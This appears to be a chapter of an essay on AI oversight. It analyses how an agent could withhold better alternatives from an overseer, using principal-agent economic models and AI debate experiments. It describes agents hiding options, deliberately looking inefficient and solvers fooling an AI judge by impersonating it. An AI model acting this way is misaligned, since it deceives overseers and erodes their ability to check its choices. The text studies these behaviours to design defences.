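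### Who draws the map

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment, human experts had chosen the alternatives for a benchmark, and the data-analysis agent only carried them out. Participants therefore never saw an incomplete set of alternatives chosen by an agent. An agent choosing its own would have to think of the alternatives and decide which were defensible. Any weak ones it included would take up the overseer's time and could act as decoys.

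The experiment also used novices recruited mainly through one university, and some of them found the tasks confusing. Professional analysts would probably name more alternatives without help, but many overseers are novices too.

Analyses are also unusually easy to map, because an agent can run another one without changing anything in the world. The server agent can't move the database in three different ways and report how each turned out. It would have to estimate the results or test the moves on a copy, so its map would be less reliable. It would also have to show the map before the move, because afterwards the overseer could only use it to learn. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues didn't measure how much computation the extra paths require, and note that this needs more study for purchases and irreversible actions.

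Some evidence suggests that agents can generate a wide range of paths. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents analyzed survey data on how immigration affects support for welfare. Together, they tried 4,392 combinations of choices, and the estimated effects ranged from negative to positive. The choice of how to measure immigration mattered most.

However, the researchers had given the agents personas with competing views, and the agents explored different parts of the range depending on their personas, then selected results that suited those personas. An overseer who read only one agent's conclusion would have seen little of this. The researchers could see the range because they logged every analysis and combined the logs.

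That suggests drawing the map from the logs of several agents instead of asking one agent which alternatives it considered. Gettys's experiments also suggest this, because pairs of people who worked separately and pooled their ideas did better than pairs who worked together. But pooled logs still can't contain a path that none of the agents tried.

Nobody in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment had a reason to omit a path, but an agent that wants the overseer to approve its decision may have one. The fault-tree results suggest that she would be unlikely to notice the omission.

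## Economic models of an agent that knows options its principal does not

An agent that omits an option may have overlooked it, but an agent with its own aims could also omit it on purpose. Economists have worked out what such an agent would hide. They call the person in the overseer's position the principal and the party who knows more the agent. In the simplest model, the agent has no private information but controls which proposal the overseer votes on.

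### Take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied referendums on public spending, such as school budgets. An official proposes a budget and the voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback set by law takes effect, which might be last year's budget or nothing. The official wants the largest budget that will pass.

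Suppose a single overseer decides instead of the voters. Her ideal budget is *m*, the fallback *q* is lower, and she minds overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. She will accept anything that is no further from *m* than *q* is, so the highest proposal she accepts is

2*m* − *q*

If the middle voter's ideal budget is 10 and the fallback is 8, she accepts up to 12. If the fallback is 0, she accepts up to 20, twice what she wants. The exact formula depends on her preferences being symmetric around her ideal. Romer and Rosenthal proved without that assumption that lowering the fallback never leads to a smaller approved budget, as long as the fallback is below what the middle voter wants.

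One of their examples is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay for a new one, although ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge either way. They also warned about zero-base budgeting, in which reviewers start each program from a budget of zero. Its supporters hoped to cut waste, but a fallback of zero strengthens the agency's bargaining position when nobody wants to lose the program.

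An overseer can use the same logic to her advantage by improving the fallback before she looks at any proposal. If a cheap backup cut the expected cost of leaving the server database alone from $40,000 to $10,000, the $12,000 offline move would no longer be better than doing nothing.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under a condition that holds in many realistic settings, someone who can make a series of proposals to a legislature gets their favorite outcome whatever the initial fallback. A single overseer facing an agent that can keep making proposals is safer than a legislature, because she can refuse them all and keep the fallback.

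### What each known foil is worth

The voters in this model may know exactly which budget they would prefer, but they can't choose it because only the official can put a budget on the ballot. An overseer can usually order any option she can name, so her choice is limited by not knowing about an option, as the voters' choice is limited by the official's control of the ballot.

The model extends easily to this case, although the extension is not in Romer and Rosenthal's paper. Suppose the overseer knows of options *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and could have any of them. She then accepts a proposal *p* only if

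|*p* − *m*| ≤ min( |*q* − *m*|, |*x*₁ − *m*|, …, |*x*ₙ − *m*| )

With an ideal of 10 and a fallback of 0, the limits are:

| Options she knows besides the fallback | Highest proposal she accepts |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| 4 | 16 |
| 4 and 7 | 13 |
| 2, 4 and 7 | 13 |
| 4 and 7 (10 is available, but she has never heard of it) | 13 |

Only the best foil the principal knows affects the limit. Adding the option at 2 to her list changes nothing because she already knows better options. The option at 10 doesn't help her either, even though it is exactly what she wants.

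In the server example, the overseer would accept a cost of up to $40,000 if the only alternative she knew about was leaving the database alone, $15,000 if she also knew about waiting until Sunday, and $3,000 if she knew about live copying. An agent that wanted approval for its $12,000 move would have a reason not to mention live copying, but it could mention waiting until Sunday and seem candid.

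### Hiding the moderate options

Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, model an overseer who decides in advance what her agent may do. The steps are:

1. The agent knows every option and the overseer knows only some. The agent can tell her about as many of the others as it likes, and she fully understands whatever it reveals.
2. She writes a list of the options the agent may use. She can list only options she is aware of.
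3. The agent learns what the situation calls for.
4. It picks its favorite option from her list.

The agent always wants somewhat more than the principal does. The model involves no payments, so it resembles setting an AI agent's permissions more closely than most economic models of contracts do.

Suppose the agent rents computing capacity, and plans are available at every price. Its favorite plan is equally likely to cost anything from $100 to $200 a day, depending on how much work there is. The overseer always prefers a plan that costs $10 less than the agent's favorite. She doesn't know how much work there is, so she lets the agent choose any plan up to a price cap.

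If she knows about every plan, the best cap *c* is the average amount she would want to spend on days when the agent wants more than *c*:

*c* = (*c* + 200)/2 − 10, which gives *c* = 180

If she knows of no plans near that price, the agent does best by hiding the plans between about $172 and $188 and revealing the rest. In general, the hidden range extends 2(√2 − 1), or about 0.83, times the disagreement on each side of the cap.

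The principal permits everything up to $172 and must then decide whether to allow the $188 plan. The agent would use that plan only on days when it wanted to spend more than $180, because on other days $172 is closer to what it wants. On the days it would use the plan, she would like to spend $180 on average, and $172 and $188 are equally far from $180, so she is willing to allow it. She would have refused if she had known about the $180 plan.

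Hiding means the agent can no longer use the plans between $172 and $180. This loss is small, because on a day when it wants a $175 plan, the $172 one is nearly as good. In return, it gets a higher limit on the days when it wants to spend much more.

Each side's loss is the average squared difference between the plan the agent uses and the one that side would have preferred. With a cap, the overseer's loss is 87 if she knows every plan and 95 if the agent hides some. Without a cap, it would be 100. Hiding a narrow range of plans therefore removes about two-thirds of the cap's benefit to her.

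Knowing about one well-placed plan would protect her. If she already knew about the $180 plan, the agent couldn't raise her cap, so it would reveal everything to get as many choices below the cap as possible. If she knew about a $183 plan instead, the agent could hide only the plans between $177 and $183. Knowing about a $120 plan wouldn't help. As in the extended agenda-setter model, the quality of the best foil she knows matters more than how many she knows.

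She might avoid the problem by permitting "any plan up to $180" without naming the plans. Auster and Pavoni assume that she permits only options she can name, because a general description could let in a harmful option she hasn't thought of, such as a cheap plan that stores customer records insecurely. If she cares only about price, a spending limit would work well.

If the principal lists what the agent may not do, the agent has no reason to reveal options she doesn't know about, because it is free to use anything she hasn't forbidden. This favors giving coding agents a list of allowed commands over a list of banned ones.

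Auster and Pavoni have some evidence from a survey of about 1,400 Italian investors on their dealings with financial advisers. Less knowledgeable investors reported that advisers offered them fewer products, which they perceived as more extreme. That fits the model, but the data are self-reported, and advisers might also offer beginners fewer products to keep things simple.

### Letting the agent come back with new options

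An overseer who suspects her list is incomplete can let the agent propose additions later, when it knows what it needs. Economists call this renegotiation. A permission prompt for a command outside the approved list works much the same way.

Suppose the agent asks one day for a $178 plan that the principal has never heard of. She infers that it wants to spend between about $175 and $183, because otherwise it would prefer the $172 plan or the $188 one. On such days she would rather have the $178 plan than let the agent choose between the other two, so she agrees.

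An overseer who knew every plan would be harder to persuade. She would realize that the agent could have asked for $177 or $179, infer that it wanted exactly $178, and hold out for something nearer her own ideal of $168. The less aware overseer doesn't know about the other plans, so she can't make that inference and accepts more proposals, and both sides can gain. Some of these proposals are bad for her. If the agent wants a $173 plan, for instance, she would do better to refuse and let it use the $172 one. On average, though, the extra flexibility benefits her.

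| Situation | Overseer's loss | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|
| She knows every plan | 87 | 27 |
| The agent hides plans from $172 to $188 | 95 | 9 |
| It hides the same plans but can propose them later | 92 | 5 |
| It hides plans from $160 to $200 but can propose them later | 100 | 0 |

The last row shows the danger of letting the agent bring up options whenever it needs them. The agent then has less reason to reveal them at the start, and it can't make the principal forget an option she has heard of, so it hides as wide a range as her existing knowledge allows. In this example, renegotiation helps her only if she already knows of a plan within about $12 of the $180 cap. If the nearest one she knows is $20 away, the agent gets its favorite plan every day, as if there were no cap.

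### An easier way that nobody mentions

The agent may also know that the work costs less than the overseer imagines. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) models the agent as a contractor whose costs the overseer doesn't know. She considers some possible costs but is unaware of others, perhaps because she has never thought of a factor that affects them. The contractor can tell her about these possibilities before she makes an offer.

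In this example, *q* units of work are worth 50*q* − 0.25*q*² dollars, a formula taken from their paper. The overseer thinks that a unit costs the contractor either $2 or $3, with equal probability, and is unaware that it could cost $1. (As in the paper, the true costs are a cent lower, so that every contractor makes a small profit.) Her best plan is to offer a choice of two contracts: $284 for 96 units, meant for a $2 contractor, and $276 for 92 units, meant for a $3 contractor.

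A contractor with a cost of $1 can keep quiet, take the first contract and make a profit of about $189. If it told the principal that a cost of $1 was possible, she would work out that only a contractor with that cost could gain by saying so. She would then offer $98 for 98 units, leaving it a profit of 98 cents.

The $2 and $3 contractors also keep quiet, because she would offer them worse terms if she thought the work might be cheaper. So when she is unaware only of low costs, no contractor tells her about them.

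A contractor does have to speak up when its costs are higher than any the principal has imagined, because otherwise she won't make an offer it can accept. Francetich and Schipper sum up the two results as "Bad news are sometimes shared, good news are always withheld." An AI agent with similar incentives would warn its overseer when a job was harder than she thought, but wouldn't tell her about an easier way to do it, such as live copying.

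Normally, the contractor's silence would suggest that something was being hidden. If a used-car advertisement leaves out the mileage, buyers assume it is high, so sellers of low-mileage cars have a reason to state it. Earlier work that Francetich and Schipper cite shows that this pressure to disclose disappears when the buyer has never thought about mileage, since she doesn't notice that anything is missing. The fault-tree experiments found much the same with car repairs.

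### Making easy work look expensive

An overseer may learn what an agent can do by watching it work, and the agent can then mislead her by how it works. Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, describe a developer who hides a faster way of working and a salesperson who deliberately underperforms. In their model, the agent chooses which methods to let the overseer see, and she sets its pay as if it had no others.

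Suppose a job is worth $100 to her and the agent can do it for $30, so there is $70 to share. The split depends on what she knows and whether she can check the agent's costs:

| | Agent gets | Overseer gets | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows all its methods | $0 | $70 | $0 |
| It hides methods, but she can check its costs | $26 | $26 | $18 |
| It hides methods and she can't check its costs | $70 | $0 | $0 |

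If the principal can't check costs, the agent claims that a $30 job costs $100, she pays that much, and it keeps the $70 difference. If she can check, the agent has to spend what it claims. It then spends about $48 on the same job, because looking inefficient raises its pay by more than the waste costs it.

Deng and Li proved that an agent with checkable costs can always secure at least 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the most there is to share. The overseer has no such guarantee in general, and her share can be close to zero. She does have one if she pays the agent a fixed percentage of the results and its methods don't differ too much in value. If its most valuable method brings in at most *L* times as much as its least valuable one, she gets at least

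(1/*e* − 1/*e*²) / (1 + ln *L*)

of the total. For *L* = 10, that is only about 7%.

An AI agent doesn't draw a salary, but its supplier may charge for the computation it uses, and so may earn more when the agent uses more of it. If the agent always used a longer method than it needed, this would look normal to an overseer who had never seen it use a shorter one.

### Remedies

The most useful protection in Deng and Li's model is checking costs, which limits the overseer's losses but doesn't reveal the hidden methods. Their overseer is unusually trusting and never suspects that the agent is hiding anything. They contrast her with the overseers in older research, who know they may be missing some of the agent's options and choose contracts that hold up in the worst case.

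Francetich and Schipper describe three proposals for getting hidden information into the open:

- An expert can reveal new considerations one at a time, and the overseer can offer a new contract after each one.
- A mediator can collect what several bidders report, tell all of them about every consideration that anyone raised, and let them revise their reports until nobody wants to add anything.
- A neutral arbitrator can handle design flaws that a seller knows about and the buyer doesn't. This works only if people can verify the flaws afterwards, and studies of real contracts find that the parties often disagree.

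The second proposal seems the most promising for AI agents, because an overseer can ask several agents about the same decision and show each one the others' answers. Like pooled logs, though, it can't reveal an option that none of the agents knows.

### Why "why not X?" can't bring up X

An overseer who knows about live copying but not what it would require can ask, "Why didn't you copy it live?" The agent can then give an estimate or try a live copy on a test database. Its answer may be wrong or dishonest, but her question has made it address the option, and she can check the answer. If she has never thought of live copying, she can't ask about it.

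Economists distinguish being unaware of an option from being certain it is irrelevant, because people in these two conditions respond to different things. Francetich and Schipper consider the question "Have you considered…?", which contains no facts. It can change the plans of someone who had never thought of the option, but it shouldn't change the mind of someone who is already certain the option is irrelevant. Asking "Have you considered copying it live?" could therefore help our overseer a great deal, but only the agent or someone else who knows the option can ask it.

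The two conditions also lead to different permissions. An overseer who can describe a $180 plan but isn't sure that anyone sells it can still permit it in case it exists. Auster and Pavoni note that such an overseer would leave no gap in her list, although the agent might still gain by keeping her unsure about which plans were available.

In an intermediate case, like Nadine Montgomery's, an overseer knows that an option exists but not the fact that would give her a reason to ask about it.

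An overseer who suspects she is missing an option, but doesn't know what it is, can ask, "What else could you have done?" The question is worth asking, but it lets the agent choose the foil. The agent in the computing example could describe the $188 plan in detail and never mention the $180 one.

### If the agent isn't trying to hide anything

All of these results depend on a conflict of interest. In the computing example, the hidden range is proportional to the disagreement, so an agent that wanted exactly what the overseer wanted would hide nothing. An AI agent could have a reason to leave out a better option even without a financial stake, for example if it mildly prefers getting its plans approved or using methods it has used before.

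The models also assume that the agent knows every option and which ones the overseer is unaware of, and that telling her takes no time or effort. Real agents often don't meet these assumptions. An honest agent might leave out live copying to keep its explanation short, because it assumed she already knew about it, or because it had never thought of it. Better incentives might help in the first two cases, but an agent can't reveal an option it doesn't know. Rewarding it for each new option might encourage it to search harder, but could also lead it to list bad ones.

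It is hard to tell from the decision alone which of these causes is responsible. An honest agent picks the best option it knows, so whenever a better one exists, the agent must have missed or misjudged it. An honest agent can therefore look suspicious when someone later finds a better option that it never mentioned.

The overseer could learn more by asking the same model about the problem in a new session, where it has no decision to defend. She might ask, "How can I move a database off a failing disk?" If it suggests live copying, which it left out when explaining its own decision, it probably knew about that option all along. It may have left the option out to save space or because it had ruled it out for a good reason, but she can now ask about it by name.

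## Debate, where a rival AI names the alternative

An overseer who questions the same model in a new session must already suspect that her agent left something out. She wouldn't need that suspicion if a second AI stood to gain by telling her. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed an arrangement of this kind:

1. Two AI systems see the same question, and each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
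2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge, who is in the overseer's position, decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. One system's win is the other's loss.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. They hoped that systems trained this way would learn to answer honestly and could then do so without a debate. An overseer could also hold a debate about a single decision, which is closer to what most experiments have tested.

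### Alaska or Bali

*AI Safety via Debate* gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. One system, Alice, says Alaska. The judge can't tell from this whether anywhere would be better. A second system, Bob, says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them sees no way to change the judge's mind and gives up.

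Bob suggested Bali because he wins the game by naming a better destination than Alaska, so the judge didn't have to think of it herself. From the argument, she also learned facts she needed to compare the two, such as how long it takes to get a passport.

If the judge can correctly rank any two destinations, the two opening answers are enough in theory. Suppose Alice names *x* and Bob can name any *y*. Alice is sure to win only if

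*c*(*y*) ≥ *c*(*x*) for every option *y*

where *c* is the expected cost. Our overseer couldn't check this condition herself without knowing every option. With a rival that wants to win, she needs only one comparison, because the rival has already searched for the option most likely to beat the agent's.

| Agent's proposal | Cost ($ thousands) | Foils that beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the database where it is | 40 | Waiting until Sunday, moving it offline tonight, copying it live |
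| Wait until Sunday | 15 | Moving it offline tonight, copying it live |
| Move it offline tonight | 12 | Copying it live |
| Copy it live tonight | 3 | None |

If the agent proposes the offline move, the rival can win honestly only by naming live copying. But if the agent proposes leaving the database alone, the rival can win by suggesting the offline move on Sunday, and the overseer may never hear about live copying. Over many rounds of training, an agent that keeps losing should learn to open with the best option, but a single debate shows the overseer only that something better than the agent's proposal exists.

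The rules can discourage an agent from mentioning the best option. If Alice responds to Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", she loses, because Bali was a good enough counter to Alaska. That makes sense for scoring the game, but someone planning a real vacation should still consider Hawaii.

### What the argument needs

The rival has to know about the better option and gain by telling the overseer about it, whereas the agent in the economic models gained from the overseer's unawareness. The judge also has to be able to compare the two options once she has heard about both. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say that only experiments can show where this holds.

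"AI safety via debate" contrasts debate with amplification, in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones for an AI to answer. Debate could still work when the useful questions are too hard for any person to think of. An overseer who wants to ask "why not X?" faces the same difficulty, because she has to think of X first. In principle, the rival AI solves this by naming X for her.

### Experiments that supply both answers

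Most debate experiments test how well a judge compares two answers, not whether a rival can find a better one. In the best-known result, from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), non-experts answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help. The questions were mostly about a text that only the debaters could read in full, and the researchers had assigned each debater an answer.

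Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, gave debaters a little more choice. In their "open debate", one debater argued for whichever of two answers it preferred, and its opponent argued for the other. But the researchers had paired the right answer with a random wrong one, so neither debater could propose a third. The researchers left a freer choice to future work.

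More recent experiments with human judges have kept this design. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote a true and a false statement about each of 100 subtopics in science and technology, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend them. The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not improve. The gain is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

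### Debaters that write their own answers

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported experiments that come closer to the vacation example. In one format, two copies of a model each solved a programming or logic problem and then argued about their solutions. A weaker model judged each solution and could find both right or both wrong. For comparison, models also defended their solutions without responding to anyone else.

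Debate made the judge less accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons and more accurate in only one. The worst results came when both solutions were wrong. On programming problems with GPT-5 models, the judge assessed 11% of these cases correctly after a debate, compared with 62% when the models didn't respond to each other. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. A weak foil in an agent's explanation may do similar harm, because showing that the agent's choice is better than the foil can look like proof that the choice is right.

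In nearly every condition, judges who saw only the solutions did as well as or better than judges who also saw the arguments. This somewhat supports showing an overseer a rival's proposal without a long argument about it. However, each solution was right or wrong regardless of the other, so a debater didn't need to find a better answer than its opponent's. On the programming problems, both GPT-5 debaters were right 82% of the time.

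### Critics that find faults but offer no alternative

Other studies from 2026 replace the second answer with a critique. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes a solution and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. For three of five pairs of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher when it heard from both than when it heard only from the proposer. There was no clear difference for the other two pairs. The score gives equal weight to recognizing right solutions and recognizing wrong ones.

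Critics helped when they were better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what they said. In one pair where the critic didn't help, researchers reviewed some of the judge's correct verdicts. Without a critic, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of them. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31% and tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable. An overseer who wants a second opinion on a plan may therefore need only one short critique, as long as she checks it.

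Training can make critics more useful, but also more slippery. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve math problems and convince a weaker AI judge that its answers were right. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, partly by inserting comments that impersonated it. Adding a critic that earned more when the judge rejected the solution largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

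(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

These critics can show that an answer is wrong without naming a better one. Kenton and colleagues point out that a judge who learns of a flaw in the reasoning may still have to work out the right answer. If a critic told our overseer that the offline move will lose orders, she still wouldn't know about live copying.

The rival also has to be rewarded for the right thing. Kenton and colleagues' default instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it earned more when the judge rejected them, so by late in training it rarely conceded. A rival that gains only by defeating the agent's plan may likewise find fault with a good one.

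### An AI that asks about another candidate

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), an AI named a rival option while groups of three people chose among three job candidates. Each person had some information that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. When a group seemed to be agreeing too quickly, the AI could play devil's advocate for another candidate, though it didn't know which candidate was best.

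With the AI's help, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. But the AI also summarized the discussion and prompted quiet members to speak, so we can't tell how much its role as devil's advocate contributed. Everyone also knew about all three candidates already, so the AI could remind people of an option they were neglecting but couldn't introduce a new one.

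None of these experiments shows whether a rival would tell a judge about an option she had never heard of. To test that, researchers could give judges a decision whose best option they probably don't know, have an agent recommend something else, and reward a rival for naming a better alternative. Judges in a comparison group could instead ask the agent, "What else could you have done?" The researchers would measure how often the rival finds the best option and how often the judge then accepts it.

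### When the rival has the same blind spot

Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both debaters, because a much stronger debater may be able to lie in ways the other can't refute. But two copies of a model that has never come across live copying will both miss it. A copy of the agent is most useful as its rival when the agent knew about the option and left it out.

Giving the copies different instructions may not help much. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (2026) compared identical copies of a small model with copies told to be careful, critical or concise, which also varied in how random their answers were. On 262 hard math problems, the share that at least one copy got right before the debate rose only from 67.8% to 70.0%. But after the debate, the majority answer of the varied copies was right at most 63.7% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the identical ones. The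 copies tended to converge, and they lost some right answers as they did.

A rival from another company is less likely to share the agent's blind spots, though it may have been trained on much of the same material. The overseer could also give the rival different information, such as the database's documentation, and ask for its proposal before it sees the agent's. If she keeps every proposal instead of asking the models to agree on one, she won't lose a good idea that only one of them had.

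### Foils chosen to persuade

A rival wins by convincing the judge, so it may choose the alternative the judge will most readily accept. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models that could choose a side tended to pick the one that suited the judge's stated outlook, even against their own earlier view. A rival that knew our overseer hated weekday outages might recommend waiting until Sunday, even though that costs more than the offline move.

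The reply is that the agent can expose a bad foil, as Alice tried to do with the passport. An early experiment by Irving and colleagues somewhat supports this. An honest player argued for the true label of a handwritten digit, and a liar for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels to a simple image classifier that acted as judge. The researchers tried all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any worked. With six pixels revealed, the honest player still won 88.9% of the time.

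That figure fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a label in advance. An overseer should therefore ask the rival to commit to one alternative at the start, so that it can't switch whenever the agent finds a flaw. Even then, the liars did best with lies that exploited the judge's weaknesses, such as passing off a 4 as a 9.

Judging a digit from a few pixels is much simpler than judging a plan from an argument. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate, although the solver also resorted to writing in capital letters and making accusations.

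### Arguments too long to check

The judge may also hear more than she can evaluate. In Kenton and colleagues' early tests, critics without a word limit wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored long answers. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

A judge with little time can sometimes learn from how easily each side meets her demands. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who consults two economists about raising the minimum wage. One has 32 historical cases that support their side and the other has 8, but the politician doesn't know who has more and can check only four from each. Both can produce four true cases, so those cases alone don't show which side has more support.

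Heckett and Conitzer's solution is to announce a random ranking of everything the economists could submit, and favor whoever submits the higher-ranked item. The better-supported economist can choose from 35,960 sets of four cases, and the other from only 70. The better-supported side therefore has the top-ranked set with probability

35,960 / (35,960 + 70) ≈ 99.8%

This method counts the true arguments on each side without weighing their importance. The offline move might have more points in its favor than live copying and still cost four times as much. The two courses of action are also fixed in advance, so the method can help judge a foil but not find one.

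*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a harder case, in which a long argument contains a mistake and even an honest rival can only guess where it is. Suppose the agent gave a 50-step argument that live copying would corrupt the data, and one step was false. A rival that challenged one step at random would find the false one only 2% of the time. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) expresses optimism that a newer form of debate can avoid this problem, but calls it an open question.

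For some decisions, the overseer can avoid the problem by asking the rival for a trial run, such as a live copy of a test database.
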